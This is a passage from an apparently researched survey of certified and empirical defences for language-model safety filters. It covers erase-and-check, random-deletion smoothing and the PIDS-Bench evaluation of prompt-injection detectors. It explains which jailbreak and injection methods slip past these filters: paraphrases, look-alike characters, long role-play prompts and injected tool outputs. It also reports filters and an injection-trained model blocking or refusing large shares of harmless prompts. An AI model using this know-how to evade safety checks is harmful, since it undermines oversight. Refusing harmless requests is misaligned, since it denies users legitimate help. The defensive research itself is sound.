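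Real errors are far from independent, because the remainders of a message closely resemble one another. DistilBERT passed 119 of the 120 harmless prompts when the procedure erased up to six scattered tokens, so the formula is much too pessimistic for that test. Still, raising $d$ only adds checks, so with the same base filter and threshold, the false positive rate cannot fall.

An operator could compensate by raising the threshold. The wrapper is in effect a new classifier that gives each message the highest score among its remainders, so the operator can choose a threshold that blocks, say, 1% of harmless messages. But the base filter flags fewer plain harmful requests at that higher threshold, which weakens the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues don't report this trade-off.

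Some false alarms would remain even with a perfect base filter. If the last few tokens of "How do I kill my neighbour's ivy?" are erased, the question becomes how to kill the neighbour. A good base filter flags that version, so the wrapper blocks the original question. The proof treats all added text as the attacker's, but ordinary words at the end of a sentence can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. DistilBERT's training method might add to the problem on realistic data, because it would label the shortened question harmless and train the base filter to let through real requests for how to kill a neighbour. The original tests used general-knowledge questions, which rarely contain fragments like this, so they would not have revealed the problem.

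Tests by other researchers gave very different false alarm rates. In *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024), which proposes a rival defence, the wrapper caught attacks well but rejected almost all of 100 real questions that people had put to chatbots. Hu and colleagues used the protected chat model as its own base filter, and one of their two models was a version of Llama 2, a family that passed 97% of harmless prompts in the original tests. Real questions are more varied than the ChatGPT-written prompts in those tests, and the instructions to the model may also have differed, but it's hard to say how much each contributed. Chao and colleagues found no substantial rise in refusals on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as their harmful ones.

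Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found both outcomes in a single study. They compared 16 defences on XSTest, a test set whose harmless questions often resemble harmful ones. Erase-and-check raised the share of harmless questions refused from 8% to 46.8% when Llama 3.1 wrote the final answers, but only from 2.4% to 2.8% with Qwen 3.5. Presumably each model served as its own base filter, which would explain the difference. With Llama, erase-and-check also reduced the share of plain harmful requests answered from 2.5% to zero. It increased the average response time by 41% with Llama and 19% with Qwen.

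### Attacks outside the guarantee

The proof applies only if the original request reappears, token for token, as one of the remainders. A paraphrase never contains the original request, so erasing tokens can't recover it. A misspelling or a look-alike letter causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because it replaces an original token, which erasing can't restore. An attacker can also add more than $d$ tokens. A limit of 20 tokens is about 15 English words, while many jailbreaks found online run to hundreds. Kumar and colleagues suggest studying changes to the request itself in future work.

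The wrapper may still catch such attacks, but only if the base filter flags one of the remainders. In tests by Chao and colleagues, it stopped every rewritten request that had worked on Vicuna, although the theorem doesn't cover rewrites. They didn't test Llama Guard without the wrapper, so it isn't clear whether erasing helped. The template with an optimised suffix was more successful, still working 8% to 25% of the time across four models. Chao and colleagues called erase-and-check the most solid of the defences they compared, but warned that their test was not adaptive.

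Mia and colleagues got weaker results when they tested erase-and-check with Llama 3.1 against nine kinds of attack. On average, it cut the attacks' success rate from 34% to 21%. The rate fell from 40% to zero for requests written in a cipher, and from 76% to 46% for one family of fluent, automatically generated jailbreaks. For two methods in which a language model rewrites the request, it rose slightly, from 22% to 28% and from 40% to 44%. With 50 requests per attack, these increases amount to two or three requests and are probably noise, but there is no sign that erase-and-check helps against rewriting. Optimised suffixes, the attack erase-and-check was designed for, never worked on this model even without a defence.

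*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested the wrapper only on fluent attacks of this kind. Its 100 jailbreaks were mostly role-play and invented scenarios. The harmful intent ran through the whole text of each one, so there was no added part to erase. Across six open models, the average attack success rate was 13.3% without the wrapper and 13.2% with it. Erasing 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt gave the same result.

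Some details of this experiment are odd, however. One model refused all 100 attacks without the wrapper but complied with 11% of them with it, and a wrapper that can only block messages shouldn't cause that. Pratap and colleagues also report 283 cases in which every remainder was unsafe, and count 91 of them as successful attacks that the defence missed. Kumar and colleagues' rule would have blocked all 283. The experiment therefore seems to have used some other rule, and is weak evidence about how often the real wrapper would stop such attacks. The paper's main argument doesn't depend on these numbers, since the theorem doesn't apply when there is no separate added text to remove.

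AI agents add another difficulty, because they make plans and use tools before they answer. Mia and colleagues tested an attack on an agent's planning. With erase-and-check, the share of harmful final answers fell from 11.5% to 1.9%, but about 90% of the agent's plans were still unsafe, almost the same as without the defense.

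## Random deletion: a guarantee against small edits

The guarantee from erase-and-check does not hold if an attacker changes a word of the harmful request itself. Random deletion gives a guarantee that holds for a few added, changed or removed words. It is a form of randomized smoothing, a family of methods that classify many randomly altered copies of an input and take a vote.

### How the vote limits an attacker

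The wrapper deletes each word of a message with a fixed probability $p$, runs a base classifier on the remaining words, and repeats this thousands of times with new random deletions. The message gets the base classifier's most frequent label. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to detect malicious software, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text.

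Suppose an attacker changes three words in a 200-word message, and the wrapper deletes 90% of the words. A typical remainder has about 20 words, and 73% of remainders contain none of the three changed words. The original message could have produced those same remainders, so the attack has no effect on their votes.

To turn this into a bound, imagine running the wrapper on the original and the altered message side by side, with the same random choice for every word they share. A replaced word and its replacement also share one choice. An added word exists only in the altered message, and a removed word only in the original. In every case, the edit leaves no trace if the wrapper deletes the word concerned, which happens with probability $p$. All $k$ edits vanish together with probability $p^k$, and the two remainders are then identical. If $\mu$ is the share of votes for "harmful" on the original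 message and $\mu'$ is the share on the altered one, then

$$|\mu' - \mu| \;\le\; 1 - p^k$$

With two labels and a simple majority, the verdict "harmful" survives any $k$ edits if $\mu - (1-p^k)$ is still above one half, or

$$\mu > \tfrac{3}{2} - p^k$$

The table shows what this requires when $p$ is 0.9.

| Edits | Chance that all of them vanish | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | above 0.600 |
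| 3 | 0.729 | above 0.771 |
| 6 | 0.531 | above 0.969 |
| 7 | 0.478 | above 1.022 |

No vote share can exceed 1, so this bound can't certify any message against seven edits, however confident the base classifier is. Raising the deletion rate increases the maximum to 13 edits at 95% and 68 at 99%, but leaves fewer words for the base classifier to use.

A 200-word message has $2^{200}$ possible sets of deletions, so the wrapper has to estimate the vote share from a sample. In the text experiments, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 remainders to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate its share, then used the lower end of a confidence interval in place of the estimate. Certifying three edits this way requires an observed share of about 78% instead of 77.1%. At their 95% confidence level, the procedure has up to a 5% chance of overstating the guarantee for any given message. However, the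 number of checks doesn't grow with message length, as it does when erase-and-check handles scattered tokens.

The guarantee is weak for short messages. At a 90% deletion rate, a 14-word request loses every word in 23% of the draws. If the base classifier labels empty text harmless, as it should, the share of "harmful" votes can't exceed 77%. That is barely enough to certify three edits, even if the classifier flags every remainder of one or more words.

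An operator can extend the guarantee for harmful messages to more edits by blocking at a lower vote share, and the malware version has adjustable thresholds for this purpose. If a filter with a 90% deletion rate blocks at a 5% share instead of 50%, the ceiling for harmful messages rises from 6 edits to 28. But the filter then also blocks any harmless message if more than 5% of its remainders look harmful, and a remainder of a few words has often lost the context that made the message harmless.

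The method suits program files well because they are long. Huang and colleagues applied it to a well-known malware detector and reached a certified accuracy of 91% against edits to 128 bytes, meaning that the detector labeled 91% of test files correctly with a guarantee against at least that many edits. With an even vote, the bound requires deleting more than 99.4% of the bytes to certify 128 edits, which would leave few chat messages readable.

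### Earlier guarantees for synonyms

The first certificates for text covered synonyms. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight similar words. A typical review in their IMDB test set has about $10^{31}$ such versions. Their method, interval bound propagation, draws a box around the vectors of each word and its permitted replacements. It then calculates the lowest and highest values that any choice of words could produce in each layer of the network. If even the worst final score gives the right label, no combination of replacements can change it.

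Their best network was certifiably correct on 74.2% of reviews, and a search for damaging replacements left it correct on 75.0%. Its true accuracy under the worst possible replacements lies between the two, so the proof underestimates it by at most 0.8 percentage points. The search reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same kind to 7.9%. The protection lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

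Jia and colleagues also considered treating all similar words as the same word, much as a spelling recogniser maps many misspellings to one input. But a chain of similar words can link words that are not similar to each other, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would have ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Interval bounds are useless on BERT because they widen exponentially with the depth of the network, according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022). *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this problem with randomized smoothing, which needs only the classifier's outputs. It replaces every word at random with one from a list of up to 100 similar words, and takes the classifier's majority vote over many such copies. A synonym's list overlaps with the original word's list, so swapping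 in the synonym often leaves the random replacements unchanged. If $q_i$ is the smallest overlap for word $i$, the vote share moves by at most $1 - q_1q_2\cdots q_k$, which is the deletion bound with overlaps in place of $p$.

Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT as the base classifier, even though the attacker could change every word. An ordinary BERT's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1% under one search attack. Longer lists make the vote more stable but obscure the review's meaning. A smaller network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88% with lists of 100 words to 68% with lists of 1,000.

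The guarantee behind the 87% figure no longer applies if the attacker adds even one word or uses one from outside the synonym table. Later work such as *CluCERT* (2025) still smooths over similar words. Random deletion instead gives a guarantee that allows any replacement word but covers only a few changes.

### Adapting the deletion rate to the length

In the CERT-ED experiments, a 90% deletion rate gave a median guarantee of two edits on IMDB reviews and six on both spam emails and unreliable news articles. Six is the maximum possible at that rate, so for at least half of the emails and articles, the guarantee was limited by the bound rather than by the classifier's confidence.

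Deleting more words would raise the ceiling, but one rate suits texts of different lengths badly. A 90% rate leaves two or three words of a 25-word review, which may not include any opinion, and 90 words of a 900-word review, which is more than a classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore made the rate depend on the number of words $n$:

$$p(n) = \max\!\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

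$m$ is the number of words that the minimum rate would leave in a text of average length. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so $m$ is 23 when the minimum rate is 90%. A 460-word review then has a deletion rate of 95%, which raises the maximum number of replaced words its guarantee can cover from 6 to 13. Reviews of average length or shorter keep the 90% rate, because a lower rate would leave many of them with no guarantee.

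The proof becomes harder because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. For a given number of edits, Huang and colleagues consider every mix of added, removed and replaced words and calculate how far the vote could move in the worst case. They then raise the number of edits until the verdict might change.

A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. This search took 8 to 12 hours per task on a data-centre GPU, but an operator has to run it only once.

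Huang and colleagues tested one encoder, RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on four tasks: predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, classifying the sentiment of IMDB reviews, detecting spam emails, and detecting unreliable news. In the table, each cell after the second column gives the accuracy on unaltered texts, then the average number of edits certified. Misclassified texts count as zero edits in that average.

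| Task | No smoothing | Fixed 90% rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

Smoothing barely lowers accuracy on spam, where evidence is spread over the whole email, but lowers it by 11 to 13 points on Yelp, where telling three stars from four may depend on a phrase. A safety filter could face either situation. A long role-play jailbreak contains plenty of evidence, but a harmful question in the middle of an ordinary document may be a single sentence, and a 90% deletion rate would remove most of it.

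Huang and colleagues report in their abstract an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of altered texts that a certificate covers. Each additional edit multiplies that number by a few million, so the improvement amounts to about five more edits. Some of the gain seems to come from deleting more words overall, not from adapting to length. When they raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 90% to 95%, the average guarantee on spam rose from 6.25 edits to 11.58, nearly as good as AdaptDel+, and accuracy barely changed.

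The team also ran five standard attacks against 200 texts per task, with votes from 100 remainders. On IMDB, an attack that swaps words for synonyms cut AdaptDel's accuracy from 86% to 48.5% and an adversarially trained classifier's from 94% to 10%. On spam, the same attack cut AdaptDel's accuracy from 96% to 94% and the adversarially trained classifier's from 97% to 51%. So voting can help a lot against attacks that aren't limited to a handful of edits. But the adversarially trained classifier did better on IMDB against both attacks that insert words. AdaptDel did about as well as deletion at a fixed rate. Each attack stopped after 3,000 queries or two hours, and reaching either limit counted as a success for the defence, so an attacker with more queries or time might do better.

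Certifying a text took two to four seconds on an A100 GPU, which is fast for this family of methods. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) note in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certifying an image typically takes tens of thousands of passes. A deployed filter could skip the certificate and only take the vote, but even 100 short passes per message would lose much of a small encoder's speed advantage.

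### A smoothed safety filter

None of those four tasks involves protecting a language model. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) did test a safety filter in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, but that filter, LlavaGuard, is a larger model that judges text and images together, not an encoder classifier. They smoothed both inputs at once, replacing words at random and adding random noise to the image. Their 400 test cases were memes whose text and picture are each harmless alone but hateful together.

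On average, the combined method certified the "unsafe" verdict against 3.07 tokens added at the end of the text, while the optimised suffixes in earlier sections usually have about 20. Against replacements anywhere in the text, the average was 0.33 tokens, so most memes had no guarantee against even one changed token. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the model's verdict on an unsafe prompt. Both averages come from a favourable subset of about 100 memes for which at least one of the compared methods could certify something.

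The results depend on an extremely low threshold. The smoothed filter blocks a meme if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe. This makes the "unsafe" verdict easy to certify, but it also means that a harmless meme is blocked if even a tiny fraction of its copies are misclassified. Certification took about 500 seconds per meme on an H100 data-centre GPU. A faster variant took 44 seconds but gave smaller guarantees.

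### Does a certificate make a filter secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, and that certificates could even do harm. One of them, Benjamin Rubinstein, also co-wrote all three of the random deletion papers.

Their main argument is that a certificate describes how stable a verdict is, not whether it is right. A classifier that gives every input the same label gets a perfect certificate for each one. The same problem arises with live messages. Suppose a filter passes a message and certifies that verdict against three edits. If that message were a harmful request disguised with three edits, the certificate would show that the filter would have passed the undisguised request too. It wouldn't show that the message is harmless or rule out a disguise made with ten edits.

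Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker doesn't have to use the distance measure the defender certified. They discuss this mostly for images, where a small rotation can lie far outside a guarantee about changes to individual pixels. They add that attackers can learn from certificates where not to search, so operators should share certificates only with people they trust. Their broadest worry is "security theater", in which people hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections.

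The paper accepts that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but argues that certificates are likely to mislead anyway because of how researchers present them. This is a claim about how people will behave, and the paper does not measure whether operators with certified models neglect other defences.

The reply seems stronger than they allow when an operator measures certified accuracy on labelled harmful messages. This avoids the problem of stable but wrong verdicts, because a missed message counts as a failure. The result gives an upper limit on how often any attack within the stated number of edits could succeed on such messages. For example, a certificate for three edits rules out every three-word universal trigger on the texts it covers, with no need to search for them.

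### Counting edits when the attacker can rewrite everything

The number of edits is a sensible measure when each edit is hard for the attacker to make. This is often true of malware, because every change has to leave the program working. But a person or a language model can easily reword a whole request, and the result may share few words with the original. On average, AdaptDel+ certified about 12 edits for spam emails of around 230 words and fewer than three for film reviews of the same length. Even swapping in look-alike letters can exceed these limits, since a misspelled word counts as one edit and an attacker can alter every word. A normaliser that reverses these swaps before the vote would help against them, but it can't undo a paraphrase.

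Larger guarantees wouldn't solve this, because a few edits can also change the correct label. "How do I kill my neighbour?" and "How do I kill my neighbour's ivy?" are two word edits apart. If a filter labels both correctly, no method can certify it against two edits to either one. Any two 12-word messages are at most 12 edits apart, so a filter certified against 12 edits to one of them would have to give every 12-word message the same label.

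Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A guarantee against rewriting would need a precise definition of which texts make the same request. The synonym tables are an attempt at such a definition for single words, but Jia and colleagues call robustness to these substitutions "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language. For whole sentences, Redwood had to ask people whether each paraphrase still contained an injury, which isn't possible for every rewrite a proof would have to cover.

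## PIDS-Bench: high test scores and many false alarms

Attack experiments and certificates both deal with harmful text changed to get past a filter, but most of the text a deployed filter processes is harmless and unaltered. Tests of over-defence have often used made-up examples. For instance, a language model wrote every sentence in NotInject. Shire and Kim also used prompts from public collections, including ones that people had typed into chatbots. Their best detector was nearly perfect on ordinary test data but blocked almost a third of the public prompts about security and related topics.

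### What the benchmark contains

The PIDS-Bench benchmark has 35,000 main examples: 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. Slightly more than half are attacks. The most common kind, at 29%, openly tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Others invent a context, give the model a role to play, try to extract protected information, hide instructions in the data that tools exchange, or encode the instructions. All the texts are single messages in English.

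Five further sets each test one possible weakness.

| Stress set | Texts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard harmless prompts | 1,472 | Harmless prompts about security and related topics |
| Altered characters | 405 | Attacks with look-alike letters, digits in place of letters, or invisible characters |
| Special fields | 2,000 | Medical, legal, financial and code texts, half of them attacks |
| Changed format | 1,998 | Harmless prompts and attacks, reformatted or surrounded by other text |
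| Balanced attack types | 2,297 | Similar numbers of each kind of attack, plus harmless prompts |

Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors on the benchmark's training set: DeBERTa-v3, DistilBERT, and a much simpler classifier that gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. They trained each one five times from different random starting points, and the results below are averages unless stated otherwise. The other four detectors were already trained: ProtectAI v2, Deepset's detector, Prompt Guard 2, and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. The main comparison uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every detector that outputs a score. All the attacks are static.

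GPT-4o-mini produced about half of the attacks in the main data by paraphrasing real ones, and it rewrote every harmless example. The generated attacks are easier to recognise. DeBERTa-v3 had an F1 of 0.997 on the part of the test set that contains them and 0.983 on the rest.

### Finding harmless prompts that look suspicious

Shire and Kim took 872 of the hard harmless prompts from public collections. Of these, 664 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest came from OpenAssistant and Dolly, two collections of instructions for training chatbots. A topic filter selected prompts about security, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), prompt design or the behaviour of language models. The filter didn't use any detector's output. Selecting prompts that a detector had flagged would have guaranteed a high false alarm rate.

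The other 600 are hand-written and fall into eight groups of 75, including security lessons, analyses of attacks, technical documentation and fiction. The writers had to include features typical of attacks but no attempt to manipulate a model.

A collection of real conversations could contain real attacks, which a detector would be right to flag. To check for this, the first author reviewed 200 of the 1,472 prompts and judged three not clearly harmless. A second annotator, who saw neither the first set of labels nor any detector's output, agreed on 199 of the 200. Shire and Kim put the labelling error at 0.5%, the rate at which the two annotators disagreed. Counting the three doubtful prompts instead gives 1.5%, but even an error rate several times higher could explain only a small part of the false alarms. Both annotators belonged to the project, and Shire and Kim leave an outside audit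 to future work.

### Good on the test set, bad on questions about security

| Detector | F1 on the test set | Public prompts blocked | Hand-written prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-weight classifier | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| Deepset | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
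| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

DeBERTa-v3 blocked 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test set, but its rate on the public prompts was about 25 times as high. It also caught at least 95.8% of every kind of attack, so an operator who saw only the ordinary results would have had no warning of the false alarms on the public prompts.

Shire and Kim also wrote keyword rules as a crude baseline. The rules caught 3.5% of the attacks in the test set but flagged 22.9% of the hard harmless prompts. Evidently, harmless writing about attacks contains more of the obvious vocabulary than most attacks do.

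The topic filter removed nearly everything that people usually ask about, so the 31% is not a forecast for a typical chatbot. It is more relevant to a help desk for programmers or a course on computer security. How much it matters elsewhere depends on how often users send prompts like those that remained.

Precision is poor when attacks are rare, even without harmless messages that resemble the public prompts. Shire and Kim calculated it from DeBERTa-v3's ordinary error rates, at the threshold that did best on the validation set. If one message in ten were an attack, 89% of the model's alarms would be correct. That share would fall to 43% at one attack in a hundred messages and 7% at one in a thousand, where DistilBERT's would be 3.8%. If one harmless message in twenty also resembled the public prompts, DeBERTa-v3's false alarms would roughly double, and its precision at the lowest attack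 rate would fall from 7% to a little over 3%.

Data from a deployed browser agent also suggest many false alarms. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started with about 1.09 million distinct web pages flagged by either the agent's injection classifier or a list of text patterns. Three large language models voted on each page and confirmed an injection in only 5.3%. This isn't the classifier's precision, because nearly half of the original pages came from the text patterns, which are a cruder test.

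### Why moving the threshold fails

Raising the threshold prevents false alarms when harmless texts score only slightly above the old one, but it would have helped little in one of the DeBERTa-v3 training runs. In that run, the classifier gave 62.8% of the hard harmless prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore spare only the 5% or so that scored in between.

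Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for their own three detectors, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the test set while blocking at most 10% of the public prompts. No threshold met both requirements in any of the training runs, though neither requirement is very strict. A filter with no false alarms on the test set could miss 9.5% of the attacks and still have an F1 of 0.95, and few operators would be happy to block a tenth of such prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest false positive rate on public prompts averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-weight classifier. The best single run, one of DistilBERT's, reached 12.3%.

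This search may have skipped the thresholds between 0.998 and 1, where an overconfident network may put many of its scores. That would have happened if it used the same steps of 0.002 that Shire and Kim used to choose thresholds. A finer search in that range might find a somewhat better setting.

The choice of threshold was also unstable. The five DeBERTa-v3 runs differed only in their random starting points, but their best thresholds on the validation set were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. F1 on the test set was still almost the same in all five, because so few ordinary texts have middling scores that any threshold in this range gives nearly the same verdicts. Which threshold comes out best can therefore depend on a handful of validation texts, and its exact value is a very poor guide to how cautious the filter is.

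Another possible explanation for the false alarms is poor calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the texts that score 0.9 really are attacks. Shire and Kim tested this explanation with temperature scaling, which divides the difference $s$ between the two raw scores by a constant $T$ before converting it into a malicious score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}}$$

The best value of $T$ for DeBERTa-v3 was about 2, so the detector had been overconfident. A text that scored 0.9 before scaling now scores about 0.75. Scaling halved the calibration error but left every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, since dividing $s$ by a positive number can't change its sign. It also can't change the order of the texts. If a harmless prompt outscored an attack before scaling, it still does afterwards, so no threshold can block the attack and pass the prompt.

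By the same reasoning, better calibration of this kind couldn't increase the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate, because that share depends only on the order of the scores. It could still help an operator interpret a score. This weakens an explanation suggested by Akinrele and Gowda (2026) in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They found that detectors with good overall rankings often caught few attacks when only 1% of harmless texts could be blocked. They attribute much of this to calibration, though they note that they didn't test it.

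### What the blocked prompts have in common

To find out what triggers the false alarms, Shire and Kim marked the public prompts with certain kinds of instruction-like phrasing, such as giving the model a role, setting up a fictional scene or telling it to run something. DeBERTa-v3 blocked 59.1% of these and 24.7% of the others. The pattern also held within a single source, so it isn't only due to some collections containing more of these prompts.

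The share of prompts blocked also depended on their source. DeBERTa-v3 blocked 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. Phrasing had a larger effect, but source still had an effect after Shire and Kim controlled for phrasing.

The effect of vocabulary is easiest to study in the word-weight classifier, because its weights can be inspected. Words for tools, system settings and disregarding instructions count heavily towards "attack", and many public prompts contain them. One request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks got a malicious score of 0.85. DeBERTa-v3 may rely on similar cues, but Shire and Kim didn't test this and call it a hypothesis.

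PIDS-Bench also suggests that training specifically on injections may cause over-defence. Its evidence is that Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard blocked fewer of the hard harmless prompts overall than its own detectors did. The results for public prompts don't fit this explanation well, because ProtectAI v2, a dedicated injection detector, blocked the smallest share of those prompts, far less than Llama Guard did.

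The particular training data may matter more. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every harmless example in the main data, while Shire and Kim describe no such rewriting for the 9,225 attacks from public datasets. A detector could therefore have learned that text in any other style is more likely to be an attack, and real chatbot users don't write like GPT-4o-mini. This can't be the whole explanation, because DistilBERT blocked only 0.2% of harmless medical texts and 1% of financial ones, which also came from outside collections.

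*When Benchmarks Lie* offers more direct evidence that detectors can learn where a text came from, although it studied classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. The classifiers were trained on 18 datasets. When the test examples came from those same datasets, a random attack scored higher than a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. When each dataset in turn was held out of training and used for testing, the figure fell to 91.2%. A separate classifier correctly identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so recognising one of these was enough to get the label right.

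### A repair that works only on similar text

Shire and Kim tried a repair similar to PIGuard's. They added 419 harmless look-alikes to the training set, where these made up about 1.5% of the data, and retrained DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT from the start. The look-alikes were written much like the 600 hand-written test prompts but did not overlap with them.

| | DeBERTa-v3 before | DeBERTa-v3 after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
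|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts blocked | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public prompts blocked | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1 on the ordinary test set | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1 on special fields | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

The repair made no difference to DeBERTa-v3 on the public prompts, although the model's results on the hand-written prompts alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. DistilBERT improved by seven percentage points on the public prompts, but its results varied so much between training runs that the improvement could be due to chance.

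Training on more look-alikes doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Shire and Kim varied the number from 100 to 419, false alarms on the public prompts showed no trend. This range is narrow, so tens of thousands might still have an effect. But with 419, false alarms on the hand-written prompts had almost vanished, which suggests that the detector had already learned what it could from these examples. It may have learned to recognise a style of writing, as Redwood suspected that its injury filter had learned the style of the attacks.

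These results add to the doubts about PIGuard's low false alarm rate on NotInject. However, Shire and Kim's look-alikes didn't target the detector's own mistakes the way PIGuard's repair texts did.

The obvious next step would be to train on real user prompts and test on prompts from a different collection, which Shire and Kim haven't tried. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to detect injections in web pages. The training pages came in pairs that were identical except that one contained an injection, so the detector couldn't rely on topic or layout. Most of the injections came from real websites. The detector blocked between 1.4% and 7.4% of harmless test pages, depending on the page format. GPT-6 Astra, a far larger general model from OpenAI, blocked 14% to 15% on the same task. But the detector's test pages came from the same collection as its training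 pages, and PIDS-Bench shows that this can make a detector look much better than it is.

Fixing one kind of error can also increase the other. Oblakov and colleagues added training data to their decoder guard in six rounds. Repeatedly, the guard either caught more harmful requests with altered characters but blocked more harmless ones with the same alterations, or blocked fewer harmless ones but missed more harmful ones.

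### Altered characters

DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, which were trained on the benchmark's own data, each caught about 99% of the 405 attacks with altered characters. The rate was 90.6% for ProtectAI v2, 48.4% for Llama Guard and 32.4% for Prompt Guard 2.

This is weaker evidence for training on altered text than it appears, because the same kinds of alteration are in both the training and test data. The test therefore shows how well detectors handle familiar alterations. Even the word-weight classifier caught 96.5%, although it can't use a spelling it hasn't seen before. Either the altered attacks contain many normally spelled words, or many of the altered spellings were also in the training data. PIDS-Bench has no attacker like the one that searched for the most damaging misspelling in each film review, which was much harder to defend against.

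Prompt Guard 2's low score probably has little to do with spelling. It caught 36.9% of attacks in the ordinary test set, and its recall on altered attacks was only about five points lower. Shire and Kim classify it as a general safety model, but Meta limited it to detecting explicit attempts to override instructions. Many attacks in PIDS-Bench use role-play, a false context or other methods, so they may fall outside that scope. The small gap is weak evidence that Meta's changes to the tokenizer help, though the two sets of attacks differ in more than their characters.

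### Legal texts, code and new formats

DistilBERT failed in opposite ways on programming and legal texts. It caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming terms, compared with 99% or more in medicine, law and finance. It rarely blocked harmless code, so an operator who looked only at user complaints would not have noticed the missed attacks. In legal texts, it caught nearly every attack but also blocked 25% of harmless texts, though this figure is very rough because it varied widely between training runs.

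The simpler word-weight classifier caught 91.6% of the same code attacks, so most of them could be detected from their wording. DistilBERT had the higher F1 on the ordinary test set, with no sign there that it would do so much worse on code. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the attacks for these fields, so real attacks on a coding assistant could be easier or harder to catch.

Changes of format caused even more false alarms. Shire and Kim took 333 of the hard harmless prompts and altered each in three ways. DeBERTa-v3 blocked 72% of them when they were inside JSON (a format that programs use to exchange data), 80% when other text surrounded them, and 92% when they followed a prefix that resembled a system prompt. The original prompts were already difficult, and the prefix may make some of them suspicious even to a person. But JSON formatting gives no such reason for suspicion, and AI agents read a lot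 of JSON.

Li and colleagues found that language models trained to resist injections react to form in a similar way. These models are not filters, but they learn from similar examples. When a prompt contained two harmless general-knowledge questions, a Llama 3 model with this training refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, apparently because injected instructions in its training data tended to come late in the prompt.

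### Comparison with tests on tool outputs

Liu tested fifteen detectors on the tool outputs that AI agents read and similarly concluded that a good score on one set of texts is a poor guide to performance on another. The agreement gives this conclusion some support because the two studies used different harmless texts, different attacks and mostly different detectors.

False alarms depended just as heavily on the kind of text. ProtectAI v2 blocked the smallest share of public prompts in PIDS-Bench, and in Liu's ordinary prose it blocked only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. But it blocked 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The false alarms in AgentDojo would have stopped 69% of the agent's tasks. Prompt Guard 2 blocked slightly more of the public prompts than ProtectAI v2, but only 0.6% of the AgentDojo outputs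 and none of those in τ-bench.

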